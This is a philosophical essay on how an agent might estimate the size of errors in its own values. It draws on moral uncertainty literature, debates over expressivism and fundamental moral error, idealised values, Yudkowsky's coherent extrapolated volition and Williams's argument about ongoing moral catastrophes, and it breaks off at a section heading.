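# Estimating how far one's own values might be wrong

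## The question and the ideas it needs

Estimating how far one's own values might be wrong is a problem in ethics, metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true) and epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief). An agent's values are the things it treats as good or important, and the weight it gives to each. To call them wrong is to compare them with a standard of correctness. Philosophers disagree about whether that standard consists of moral facts or of the agent's own judgements after more thought. The size of an error is the distance between the values and the standard, on some stated measure.

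A person can know all the relevant facts and still be wrong about values. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she doesn't know whether she may eat out because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord regard this kind of uncertainty as the norm, given how hard ethics is and how widely people disagree about it. Their book is about how Alice should act while she remains unsure, and it contains little about how confident she should be in her present view or how far wrong that view might be.

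### Probability and size

An agent can be almost certain that it has made a mistake and still have little reason to worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* mentions people drawn to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. Such a person may spread their credence (degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1) over many versions with slightly different weightings, giving less than 0.01 to even the one they find most likely. By their own estimate, they are then more than 99% likely to have the weighting wrong. If all the credible versions are close together, the mistake is still small.

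The reverse also happens. Suppose someone has 49% credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and can do something that very slightly benefits a human but massively harms those animals. The most probable view permits the act. Acting on that view seems reckless, and the entry's general point is that a 51% chance of doing something slightly wrong is better than a 49% chance of committing an atrocity.

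The usual way to combine the two quantities is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, must treat a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. If a partial cure has value 90, a full cure 100 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0 and A has 90. Jill should prescribe A, even though it is the only drug she knows is not the best available. A is certain to fall short of the best drug by 10, while B has a one-half probability of falling short by 200.

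### What an agent judges good and what moves it

"My values may be wrong" can mean that my evaluative beliefs (my beliefs about what is good or right) may be wrong, or that my motivations may be. Many people admit the second without any doubt about ethics, because they know what matters but find that something else motivates them.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, distinguishes valuing a thing from desiring it and describes two ways in which they diverge. In the rarer case, a person desires something they don't value at all. For example, a squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees no value in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. More commonly, a person values what they desire, but the strength of their desire doesn't match the value, so what they want most strongly is not what they value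 most. For Watson, valuing and desiring differ in where the want comes from and what role it plays among the person's ends. The object of the want doesn't show whether a person values it or only desires it, since two people can want the same thing for quite different reasons.

Not everyone accepts such a clean separation. *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, an article in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, defends the older idea that a desired object seems good to whoever desires it. On that account, what the squash player has an urge to do would seem good to the player in some way. But something can seem good to an agent without the agent judging it good, so the agent could reject the appearance as it might reject an optical illusion.

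The distinction affects what an agent can estimate. If someone believes that a unit of animal welfare deserves half the weight of a human unit, but shops and votes as though it deserved 0.3, they can estimate the gap between their motives and their beliefs as 0.2 without settling any question in moral philosophy. That figure doesn't measure how far their belief is from the correct weight. Their motive could be closer to the correct weight than their belief is, as it would be if the correct weight were 0.2.

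Error in the evaluative beliefs themselves is harder to estimate, because an agent that believed the correct weight was 0.5 would already have 0.5 as its belief. But it can divide its confidence among several candidate weights.

### Credence, variance and calibration

Suppose an agent gives credence 0.25 to the claim that the correct animal weight is 0.1, credence 0.5 to 0.3 and credence 0.25 to 0.5. Its expected weight, the average of the candidates with each counted in proportion to its credence, is 0.3. Variance measures how widely the candidates spread around that average. It is the average of their squared distances from 0.3, taken in the same proportions, which is 0.02 here. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.14 and has the advantage of being in the same units as the weights. If the agent acts on 0.3, it has a one-in-two chance of being wrong, and its average error,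 including cases where the error is zero, is 0.1. A second agent with the same expected weight but all its credence between 0.29 and 0.31 would have a far smaller variance, and could not consistently think itself wrong by more than 0.01.

It is debatable whether anyone can properly assign such numbers to moral claims. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* lists intermediate probabilities for moral propositions among the most serious worries about treating moral doubt like factual doubt. MacAskill and his co-authors use exact credences, but only for convenience, and believe their arguments would still hold with vague ones.

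Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, her forecasts are well calibrated at that level. A forecaster can be well calibrated but uninformative, for instance if she announces the yearly average every morning. An agent's credences about values can likewise be wide and well calibrated, or narrow and badly calibrated. Checking calibration requires a record of correct answers, which an agent does not have for its own deepest values.

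Published estimates of animal welfare show such a spread. The research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated "welfare ranges", the difference between the best and worst states an animal can experience, with the human range set at 1. Its median for pigs is 0.515, with a 5th percentile of 0.005 and a 95th of 1.031. For chickens the median is 0.332, and the 95th percentile (0.869) is more than 400 times the 5th (0.002). The figures include the probability that the animal is sentient. They compare the intensity of experiences at a given time and leave out length of life, among other things, so they do not mean that three chickens are worth one person.

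Rethink Priorities calls these numbers placeholders. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, calls the project the most comprehensive attempt so far to compare welfare between species, but thinks many readers place too much confidence in it. Another reason for caution in using the intervals to measure moral doubt is that the researchers assumed hedonism (only good and bad experiences make up welfare) and unitarianism (equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them). They suggest that giving up hedonism might lower the animal figures by about two thirds. An agent that treated the interval from 0.002 to 0.869 as its whole uncertainty about chickens would leave out its doubts about both assumptions.

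### Three measures of error

Suppose an agent counts a unit of human welfare as 1 and a unit of animal welfare as 0.3, but the correct weight for the animal unit is 0.5.

The simplest measure counts mistaken judgements, but the count depends on how one divides judgements up. This agent has one mistake if we count weights, but indefinitely many if we count verdicts about particular trades, because it will misjudge every offer to give up between 0.3 and 0.5 human units for each animal unit gained. Counting also treats a trivial mistake and a terrible one alike.

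Another measure is the distance between the weights the agent uses and the correct ones, here 0.2. With several weights, one option is to report only the largest gap. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses a definition of this sort to study artificial agents that can rewrite their own decision rules. It compares a utility function u, which scores each possible history of actions and observations between 0 and 1, with the correct function u\*. The error ε is the supremum of |u − u\*| over all histories, meaning the smallest number that no gap exceeds. This definition covers the scores of whole histories, so applying it to weights is an adaptation. Neither version measures how many entries are wrong, so an agent with one weight off by 0.2 gets the same result as an agent with fifty weights off by 0.2.

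The third measure is the loss from acting on the wrong values, which is the worth of the best available option minus the worth of the option the agent picks, both scored by the correct values. Suppose option A gives 10 human units, and option B gives 8 human units and 6 animal units. The agent gives animal units a weight of 0.3, so it scores A at 10 and B at 8 + 6 × 0.3 = 9.8, and picks A. With the correct weight of 0.5, B is worth 8 + 6 × 0.5 = 11, so the agent loses 1. If B had only 2 animal units, it would be worth 9, and the agent would lose nothing by picking A, even with the same wrong weight.

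| Animal units in B (with 8 human units) | Agent's score for B | Correct score for B | Agent picks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | 9 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 10 | A | 0 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 11 | A | 1 |
| 7 | 10.1 | 11.5 | B | 0 |

If B has 7 animal units, the agent underrates it by more than before but loses nothing, because even its low weight on animals favours B. The error causes a loss only when B has more than 4 animal units and fewer than about 6.7. More generally, the agent chooses wrongly when it misjudges the difference between two options by more than the margin it sees between them. In the earlier case, it thought A was better by 0.2 but had underrated B by 1.2, so it lost 1.0 by choosing A.

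Tětek and his co-authors prove that, for their agents, the distance between an agent's utility function and the correct one limits the loss. An agent that perfectly maximises a utility function with error ε can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best alternative by at most ε, so it loses at most 2ε at each step. If each later step counts for γ times the one before (γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1), the total loss cannot exceed 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the cap is 1, out of a maximum attainable value of 10. The cap is for the worst case, and when the errors fall at random in either direction, the agent in their sample environment loses only a quarter of that on average.

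To estimate its loss in advance, an agent needs credences about the correct values and some idea of the choices it will face. The agent that divided its credence among 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 would choose A over the version of B with 6 animal units. It would lose 1 if the correct weight were 0.5 and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is 0.25.

MacAskill and colleagues make a calculation of the same form for a charitable foundation with $10 million. The money would buy 100,000 years of healthy human life if spent on malaria nets, or improve the living conditions of 380 million hens for a year if spent on campaigns for cage-free eggs. The foundation's leader is 99% confident that the improvement has no value, and gives 1% credence to its being worth a hundredth of a healthy human year per hen. The expected value of the campaigns is therefore 38,000 human years, so she should fund the nets. But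 if the 1% view is correct, the campaigns would have been worth 3.8 million human years, and she loses the equivalent of 3.7 million by choosing the nets. Her expected loss is 1% of that, or 37,000 years. At the nets' price of $100 a year, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to learn the answer before she decides. They stress that the example is idealised and some of its numbers invented, but it still shows how an improbable error can dominate the estimate. They add that the information would be worth nothing to someone whose choice it could not change.

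### Whether moral theories share a unit

Measuring either distance or loss requires the agent's values and the correct values to use the same unit. In the example, the human unit counted as 1 in both sets of values. Whole moral theories may have no such fixed point in common.

On the standard reading, a theory on which option A beats B by as much as B beats C is one on which B for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. A theory's ranking of gambles therefore fixes how its differences compare with one another, but it doesn't fix the unit, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged. If theories contain nothing beyond such rankings, it makes no sense to ask whether one unit on a utilitarian scale is larger than one unit on a Kantian scale. Suppose an agent can kill one person to save five. On a utilitarian view, refusing means a net loss of four lives,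 while under an absolute prohibition, acting means committing a forbidden killing. An agent torn between the two views can say how probable each is and count the choices on which they disagree, but it has no obvious figure for how much it stands to lose.

MacAskill and his co-authors think the argument proves too much, since some comparisons look easy. Take two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures, with an animal life at half the value of a human one. On the natural reading, both value 100 humans at 100, and adding 800 animals brings the second theory's total to 500. One rival proposal rescales the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for each. This reduces the value of the 100 humans under the second theory from 100 to 20, which implies that anyone who came to care about animals must care one-fifth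 as much about people as before. Tarsney likewise argues that precise comparisons are often possible within classes of theories that share principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that relying on common ground doesn't suggest how to compare theories as far apart as the utilitarian and the Kantian. For theories that cannot be compared, MacAskill and his co-authors would rescale each so that its scores have equal variance, which gives every theory an equal say in decisions but doesn't define the size of a moral error.

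Even closely related views can be compared in more than one way. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if ordinary morality gives animal welfare 1/10,000 of the weight of human welfare, one can make the two equal by raising the weight of animal welfare to the human level or by lowering the weight of human welfare to the animal level. They regard both as legitimate views that an agent might hold. In their illustration, eating chicken scores −9,900 on the first view and −0.99 on the second.

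The animal-weight example has the same ambiguity. Keeping the animal unit at 0.3 and lowering the human unit to 0.6 also gives the correct two-to-one ratio. Option A is then worth 6 and option B 6.6. The agent's choice is still wrong, but the largest gap between its weights and the correct ones doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, while its loss falls from 1 to 0.6.

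## What values could be wrong relative to

The examples so far used 0.5 as the correct animal weight without explaining what would make it correct. One answer is that moral facts make it correct, whatever anyone thinks. Another is that the weight is correct for a particular agent because it is part of that agent's idealised values, the ones it would have after learning more and reflecting well. Expressivists instead ask what state of mind a person is in when they say "I may be wrong about this". These accounts differ on how large an error can be and whether an agent can estimate it.

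### Moral facts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes minimal from robust moral realism. Minimal realists reject both noncognitivism (moral judgements are not beliefs) and error theory (they are beliefs, but mistaken, because nothing has the moral properties they ascribe). Robust realists add that moral facts are objective, so they don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Only robust realism puts the standard of correctness entirely outside the agent.

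If robust realism is true, nothing in an agent's psychology limits how wrong its values could be. The agent could learn every non-moral fact, remove every inconsistency and reflect indefinitely, and still give animals a weight of 0.3 when the correct weight was 0.5 or even 5. Reflection helps only if the agent's moral judgement tends to track the moral facts, which critics doubt, partly because of how evolution shaped human values.

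Some philosophers, including some Kantians, think that all fully informed and rational agents would agree about morality. If they are right, it would be hard to explain how a moral view could remain wrong after thorough reflection. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, thinks this optimistic view is false. He also finds robust realism mysterious, because many of its defenders say that moral facts are not natural facts but somehow depend on them, and that people detect them by a special kind of intuition.

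In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) uses Allan Gibbard's example of an "ideally coherent" Caligula who aims only to maximise suffering. This Caligula's beliefs and desires fit together perfectly, and he would welcome no change to them. A realist will say that his moral faculties are faulty, but he could say the same about hers, so she needs some reason to think that hers are the ones that work. Until she has one, her estimate of her own error has to include the possibility that her values are coherent but wrong.

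### Expressivism

Expressivists think moral judgements are more like desires than descriptions. In the simplest version, someone who says "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing. Early expressivists such as A. J. Ayer concluded that the sentence is neither true nor false, but people ordinarily call such sentences true or false. Simon Blackburn wanted to preserve ordinary moral talk. His project, which he called quasi-realism, was to show that an expressivist can sincerely say the things that make people sound like realists.

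Much of this is fairly easy. An expressivist can talk about moral truth if thinking it true that stealing is wrong is just thinking that stealing is wrong. She can also say that torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, because she disapproves of torture even in imagined circumstances where everyone, including her, likes it.

Mistakes are harder to account for. Bex-Priestley points out that a man who believes the cat is on the mat when it isn't has made a mistake, whereas a man who wants it there when it isn't is merely unsatisfied. An expressivist can call other people or her own past self wrong, since she only has to disagree with them. But she can't do this with her present views, because she can't judge that stealing is wrong and also that this judgement is false. Yet people often say "I think so, but I might be mistaken", like a passenger who tells the driver that she doesn't think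 any cars are coming but might be wrong.

In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn explains what it is to doubt one's own moral opinions. He admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence, and he sees that people who lack them form bad opinions. It would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. So when he thinks that one of his moral opinions may be mistaken, he is thinking that he might drop it if he improved in these respects. This is meant to describe the doubter's state of mind, not to define moral error. For expressivists, what makes an opinion false is a question for ordinary moral argument.

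Bex-Priestley imagines a great hall of hypothetical observers, arranged by how informed and how sensitive they are. He places himself at sensitivity level 9 and information level 12, and judges that it was wrong to invade Iraq in 2003. The observer he admires most, Irene, is at 97 and 99. Doubting his judgement roughly means thinking that Irene may disagree. But Irene may admire someone else, and the chain may continue until it reaches Edna, who is content with her own position. If the chain never ends, what matters is whether the observers reach a point after which no further inquiry would overturn their verdict. On this picture, the natural measure of a person's error is how far their present view is from the view at the end of the chain.

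### Egan's argument

Egan (2007), in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, grants that this account explains much of our moral doubt, but argues that it fails for fundamental errors, which are mistaken values that would survive every improvement the agent would endorse.

Egan calls a belief stable if the believer would keep it through every change they would count as an improvement. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, notes that this doesn't specify when the believer has to endorse the changes. They might judge a whole series of changes by the standards they hold now, judge the whole series by the standards they would hold at the end, or judge each change by the standards they hold when it happens. Ridge thinks Egan's argument needs the last reading, because only then does the believer have no rational way to give the belief up.

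Egan starts from the principle that I have no guarantee, before any evidence about myself, against a kind of moral error that other people can make. He calls this No Smugness. Blackburn had accepted it when he refused to exempt himself from the defects he saw in others.

The next premise, Fundamental Fallibility, is that people's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken. Caligula's belief that he ought to torture people is stable because no change he would consider an improvement would alter it. Anyone who thinks torture is wrong must think he is mistaken. An expressivist can easily say this, because when she calls him wrong she is expressing her own disapproval, not predicting how he would change.

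Egan then applies Blackburn's account to the expressivist's own beliefs. One of her beliefs is mistaken only if some improving change would lead her to abandon it, and stable only if no improving change would. No belief can be both, so she has a guarantee against fundamental error, which Egan calls First-Person Immunity. She can't extend the guarantee to other people, because she has already agreed that Caligula is fundamentally mistaken. Claiming a guarantee that others lack contradicts No Smugness. Ridge also doubts that the position is coherent, since every other expressivist can reason the same way and claim the same special guarantee.

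If Egan is right, an expressivist can think that Caligula's values are hugely and permanently wrong. But when she estimates her own error, she must set the part she could never correct to zero before looking at any evidence about herself.

### Replies to Egan

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused a belief that would survive every real improvement in the believer's judgement with one that would survive every change the believer would recognise as an improvement. Blackburn accepts that the first kind of belief is true, but not that the second kind must be. A landowner, for example, might never regard listening to his serfs as an improvement in his judgement. His belief that serfdom is just might then survive every change he would recognise as an improvement, but collapse if he listened to them. Blackburn therefore seems able to admit that he might be making the same kind of mistake.

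Ridge accepts the distinction but thinks it doesn't settle the matter, and Lenman also doubts that it is enough. Sebastian Köhler argued in 2015 that Blackburn had never explained what state of mind a person expresses by saying "I might be stably mistaken". Suppose an expressivist says that her view would survive every change she considers an improvement, but that some real improvement might still overturn it. When she calls a change an improvement, she expresses approval of it. But the changes she approves of are the ones she considers improvements, and she has said her view would survive all of those. We can describe the landowner's mistake because we approve of listening to serfs and he doesn't, but the expressivist doesn't differ from herself in what she approves of. Ridge warns that simply assuming this would beg the question against Blackburn. He still thinks quasi-realists owe an explanation,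 since they set out to earn the right to talk like realists.

Ridge's own explanation relies on the difference between what would happen and what could happen. I can be confident that my pen would fall if I dropped it and still admit that it might not, because I haven't ruled out every strange circumstance. Similarly, Ridge believes that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, and he may expect this belief to survive any further evidence and reflection. But he also gives a tiny credence to possibilities in which, by his own standards, he could abandon it. He can therefore hold that the belief would survive further inquiry and also that he might be mistaken, because the second claim requires only that he hasn't ruled out those possibilities with certainty.

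The contradiction returns if someone is certain that no possible series of improvements could overturn the belief, a property Ridge calls hyper-stability. Ridge replies that nobody should be that certain of a substantive moral view. Several very able philosophers defend error theory, according to which nothing is good as an end, and he thinks it would be arrogant to give their arguments no credence. On this view, someone who claims such certainty is smug, but expressivism doesn't cause the smugness.

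This solution needs credences in moral claims, and Ridge admits that he assumes expressivists can make sense of them. Michael Smith had argued that they can't, because they can't distinguish how important someone thinks something is from how confident that person is about it, or from how robust the judgement is. The objection also applies to estimates of error size. In an earlier example, an agent had credence 0.25 that the correct animal weight was 0.5. If a moral judgement is an attitude that varies only in strength, it is unclear how its strength could represent both numbers.

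Bex-Priestley thinks Ridge confuses two vices. Being certain that I will never change my mind is misplaced certainty, whereas smugness in Egan's sense is claiming a guarantee against a kind of error that others can make. He also argues that the asymmetry remains even for someone who is certain of nothing. An expressivist may not know which of her judgements are stable, but she should allow that some of them may be. She must then accept that each of her judgements is true if it is stable. To deny this, she would have to approve of a series of changes while believing both that her judgement might not survive them and that it must. A realist can consistently deny it.

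Ridge had considered a similar case, in which one of his judgements became hyper-stable. He answered that he would judge his more dogmatic hypothetical self by his actual standards. This answer works if the hypothetical self has different standards, but Bex-Priestley is talking about judgements a person may already hold stably by their current standards.

Bex-Priestley concludes that Egan was right about First-Person Immunity but wrong to think it a problem. An expressivist could restore the symmetry by denying that anyone can be fundamentally mistaken, either because everyone's inquiries would eventually converge or because settled eccentrics have their own truth. Bex-Priestley can't accept that Caligula speaks the truth, so he gives up No Smugness. He can still doubt any particular moral belief of his and learn from people who are better at ethics than he is. He has also learned from experience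 that the people he meets can reach the truth as well as he can. But he can't think that he is permanently cut off from it. This guarantee covers only his present self, so he has to check his past and future selves by experience, just as he checks strangers.

This may well be harmless in ordinary moral life, but less so for someone trying to estimate their own error. Caligula could become an expressivist and derive the same guarantee for his values, so the guarantee can't be evidence that a person's values are anywhere near correct. Bex-Priestley would answer that he can reach the truth because, unlike Caligula, he has features that make him a fairly decent moral inquirer. But he has to use his own moral outlook to decide which features those are.

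Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons reject Egan's demand. They argue that the thought "I may be fundamentally mistaken" belongs to metaethics and not to ordinary morality, so quasi-realists don't have to accommodate it, and that the resulting attitude to other people isn't objectionably smug. But the thought doesn't seem to belong only to metaethics. Someone who reads about thoughtful, sincere defenders of slavery may wonder, without any theory of moral language, whether she has a blind spot that no amount of reflection would reveal.

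More sophisticated versions of Blackburn's strategy explain my doubt as the thought that an observer or adviser I approve of might reject my view. This seems to commit expressivists to a substantive moral theory, on which right and wrong always match an ideal adviser's verdicts. Many people who doubt their moral views don't accept any such theory, and expressivists meant to leave open whether one is true. Bex-Priestley tries to avoid the commitment by saying that the best observers believe what is true, but that their believing it doesn't make it true. An expressivist would still have to accept that her stable beliefs always match the moral truth.

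Lenman approaches the problem by asking why smugness is a vice. People who disagree have to live together, so they need to talk, and they talk badly if they are dogmatic or have no confidence in their convictions. He thinks the main requirement is reciprocity, meaning that I shouldn't expect you to be more open to changing your mind than I am. An expressivist can meet this requirement whatever her theory implies about fundamental error. Lenman also conjectures that human disagreements are seldom fundamental, since people who disagree nearly always agree on a huge amount else.

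He then imagines the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs are alien and perhaps horrible. He sees no prospect of forming a moral community with them and no point in calling them wrong, and describes them instead as "just very different". Following Gibbard, he thinks expressivists need only a modest objectivity, enough for people to reason together about how to live, and not a grandiose kind that would cover every conceivable creature.

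Reciprocity is a good rule for arguments, but two people can be equally open-minded and both badly wrong. The rule also doesn't help someone reflecting alone. And Lenman gives up the standard of correctness by declining to call the Others wrong, in the case where two sets of values are furthest apart.

### Idealised values

According to idealising subjectivism, a thing is valuable relative to an agent because the agent would value it if they were better informed and had reflected more, in certain specified ways. On this view, an agent's values can be mistaken even if there are no independent moral facts. Suppose a woman cares about a robot dog's happiness because she thinks it is conscious, and would stop caring if she knew it wasn't. By her own idealised standard, she is giving its happiness weight that she shouldn't.

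A simpler subjectivist might compare moral preferences to a taste for apples. There is then no standard by which her values could be wrong, though she can still choose bad means to her ends. She may give some weight to the values she expects to have in ten years, but nothing in her view makes that change a correction.

An idealising subjectivist can be wrong about her values, because they depend on what she would value after idealised reflection. But there are many ways to idealise a person, and they need not lead to the same values, so predicting the result may not be easier than discovering independent moral facts.

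Suppose Nadia gives a hen's pain 0.3 times the weight of an equally intense human pain, as a compromise between two beliefs. She accepts a general principle that a pain's weight should depend only on what it does to the life of whoever feels it, which she thinks implies a weight of 0.5 for hens. She is also sure that sparing one child a pain matters as much as sparing ten hens an equal pain, which implies 0.1.

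Two procedures for idealising Nadia give her all the relevant facts and unlimited time, and require her to end with consistent views. They differ in what she gives up when a principle conflicts with a judgement about a case. One procedure favours general principles, much as scientists favour simple theories, so she abandons her judgement about the child and ends at 0.5. The other favours firm judgements about cases, so she qualifies the principle and ends at 0.1. Neither result depends on a mistake of fact or logic.

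Nadia's present weight is 0.2 too low by one standard and 0.2 too high by the other. In the earlier choice between 10 human units and a mixture of 8 human and 6 animal units, she loses 1 unit by using her present weight if 0.5 is correct and nothing if 0.1 is. Averaging the two endpoints doesn't help, because the average is 0.3, her present weight. She would then have no error, although both procedures lead her to reject that weight.

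Nadia might look for a procedure that is best regardless of her attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, since it would leave her nothing more to learn from the world. But the facts about hens don't determine whether her principle should give way to her judgement about the child. Where she ends up might also depend on the order in which she learned things. A being that knew everything would also be so unlike Nadia that its authority over her is doubtful. If it wanted things she couldn't understand, she would have no obvious way to tell whether it had seen something important or had become a different sort of creature.

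Alternatively, Nadia could use whichever procedure she favours now. But she may be as torn about procedures as she is about hens, and relying on her present views about procedures would treat them as immune from error, even though people sometimes reject a method of reflection when they see where it leads. If she instead asks which procedure she would favour after being idealised, she needs a procedure to answer that question. Each procedure may also lead her to endorse it. After following her principles to 0.5, Nadia will probably think she was right to put principles first, but a victim of thorough brainwashing may be just as pleased with what happened to them.

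Longer reflection might make the procedures agree, and for some of Nadia's values it probably would. Hardly any reasonable procedure would leave her indifferent to children's pain, so she can be fairly confident that she isn't badly wrong to care about it. She can also tolerate some vagueness, just as we can call people bald without knowing exactly how many hairs a bald person may have. But if the two procedures remain 0.4 apart on hens, there is no single answer to how wrong she is about them.

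How much a person lets reflection change her values also affects her estimate of how wrong they might be. If she intends to protect her firmest convictions throughout, she can predict much of the outcome and will expect only small errors. If she protects nothing, she may expect large ones. She may also find that reflection never settles, because at some point she has to commit to a way of reasoning and no further fact determines which one. In that case there may be no fact about what her idealised values are.

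### Distance, spread and muddle

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed three terms to describe the gap between what a person decides now and what they would want after such improvements. He was writing about AI design, and proposed that a future superintelligent system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes agreed. To work this out, the system would need a procedure, which he called a dynamic.

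Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Fred chooses A, but in an obvious sense he wants B. More ambitious extrapolations go further from anything Fred has decided, and Yudkowsky wanted to describe how they might become less trustworthy.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self, and how firm the steps leading to it are. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At a medium distance, he would need extended education and argument before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. At a long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. In Yudkowsky's medium-distance example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people but really because Fred hates him. Fred believes hatred never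 justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if he felt less hatred.

Spread measures how unpredictable or random the result is, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle measures self-contradiction, as when a person wouldn't want the banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Becoming a better person can increase spread, because one undecided question about what kind of person to become may affect many other choices. It can also reduce spread. Yudkowsky imagines someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

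Distance in this sense is different from error size. The owner of the robot dog needs only one sentence of explanation to lose all her concern for its happiness, while a philosopher might need years of argument to change the weight they give animals from 0.3 to 0.31. Spread is closer to the standard deviation used earlier. If a procedure were equally likely to take Nadia to 0.1 or 0.5, depending on what she read first, the standard deviation of her endpoint would be 0.2. She would be muddled if she regretted whichever endpoint she reached.

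But in the original example each of Nadia's procedures has a predictable result, so neither has any spread. The gap of 0.4 comes from the choice between them. Yudkowsky proposes making that choice by having people's wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which raises the same problem again for an agent who is torn about procedures.

Yudkowsky used distance, spread and muddle to decide how cautious the system should be. As they increased, the case for bringing something about would weaken much faster than the case for preventing something. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our far-future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this may be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle became too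 great, a young system should leave the problem and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. He described the three quantities as ad hoc and expected to replace them.

### What an agent can estimate under each standard

Suppose Tomas gives animals a weight of 0.3. He has chosen a procedure for reflecting but hasn't carried it out. He has 90% credence that it would leave the weight unchanged and 10% credence that it would raise it to 0.5.

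If his idealised values are the standard, his expected error is 10% of 0.2, or 0.02. He can improve this estimate by learning how people like him change their minds, or by doing some of the reflection. If other procedures seem equally reasonable to him, he needs a separate figure for each and may have to report a range.

As an expressivist, Tomas can use the same predictions as long as the procedure consists of changes he would endorse at each stage. When he doubts the weight, he doubts whether it would stay the same after those changes, and 0.02 is how far he expects them to move it. If Egan and Bex-Priestley are right, he can't add an allowance for mistakes that no such change would ever reveal, except when he estimates the errors of other people or of the person he will be in thirty years.

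A realist also has to account for the possibility that his own reflection misleads him about the moral facts. Suppose Tomas is a realist with 20% credence that his reflection is no guide to them, and he thinks the correct weight in that case is 0.9, which is 0.6 away from his own. If he expects an error of 0.02 when his reflection is a good guide, his overall expected error is 80% of 0.02 plus 20% of 0.6, or 0.136. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that reflection misleads him, and he can't check whether 20% and 0.9 are sensible numbers by doing more reflection of the same kind.

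He may also be unsure whether realism is true. If he gives equal credence to realism and the idealised standard, his expected error is the average of 0.136 and 0.02, or 0.078. Of that, 0.06 still comes from the possibility that moral facts exist and his reflection fails to track them.

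## Past changes of values as evidence of present error

Tomas thought there was a 20% chance that his reflection fails to track the moral facts, but he couldn't check by further reflection whether 20% was a sensible figure. History provides another kind of evidence. Many people have felt as sure of their values as he does, and they or their descendants later came to think those values badly wrong.

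### Williams's inductive argument

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that liberal Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably committing serious wrongs without knowing it. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is grave (closer to death or slavery than to insult) and large in scale, and if many members of the society share responsibility for it.

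Williams's argument starts from the sincerity of past wrongdoers. Crusaders, inquisitors and conquistadors killed and tortured people in the name of a God they called good and just. Williams finds it hard to believe that so many people only pretended to care about justice and honour, so he concludes that people can have horrific moral blind spots. He then claims that almost every society has had them. He doubts that many societies apart from his own avoided oppressing people because of their race, gender, religion or parentage, starting unnecessary wars, and torturing people as a matter of course.

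Williams adds that our position resembles that of the Romans, who thought themselves civilised because, unlike the "barbarians", they had abolished human sacrifice. This was real progress, but they still crucified people and kept slaves, and they didn't realise how much progress was still to come. We can also see how far our values have improved on earlier ones, but not how much they still need to improve. So we probably have major blind spots too, although some generation could be the first to get everything right. Williams also has a separate argument, based on the number of ways a society could go wrong.

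Williams admits that he isn't a historian and that his picture of sincere wrongdoers is largely an impression. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams has argued that people who took part in practices such as slavery often showed affected ignorance, meaning that they chose not to know what they could and should have known. If she is right, many past blind spots were partly voluntary. Past errors would still be evidence of present ones, since people today can avoid uncomfortable knowledge too, but an agent would have some idea where to look for its own errors.

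The historical record should be given less weight as evidence about values, because Williams counts catastrophes caused by factual mistakes as well as moral ones. One antisemite may support genocide because he thinks it is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus, and another because he believes in a Jewish conspiracy against civilisation. Williams treats them as taking part in the same crime, which is reasonable for his purpose. But the second man's mistake is factual, and correcting it might change what he supports without changing what he values. Some of the societies on Williams's list may therefore have had better values than their conduct suggests.

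Williams writes for fellow moral realists, but others can use a version of his argument. An idealising subjectivist could say that most slaveholders would have rejected slavery after learning more and thinking harder, so they were wrong by their own idealised standard.

### What a record of corrections predicts

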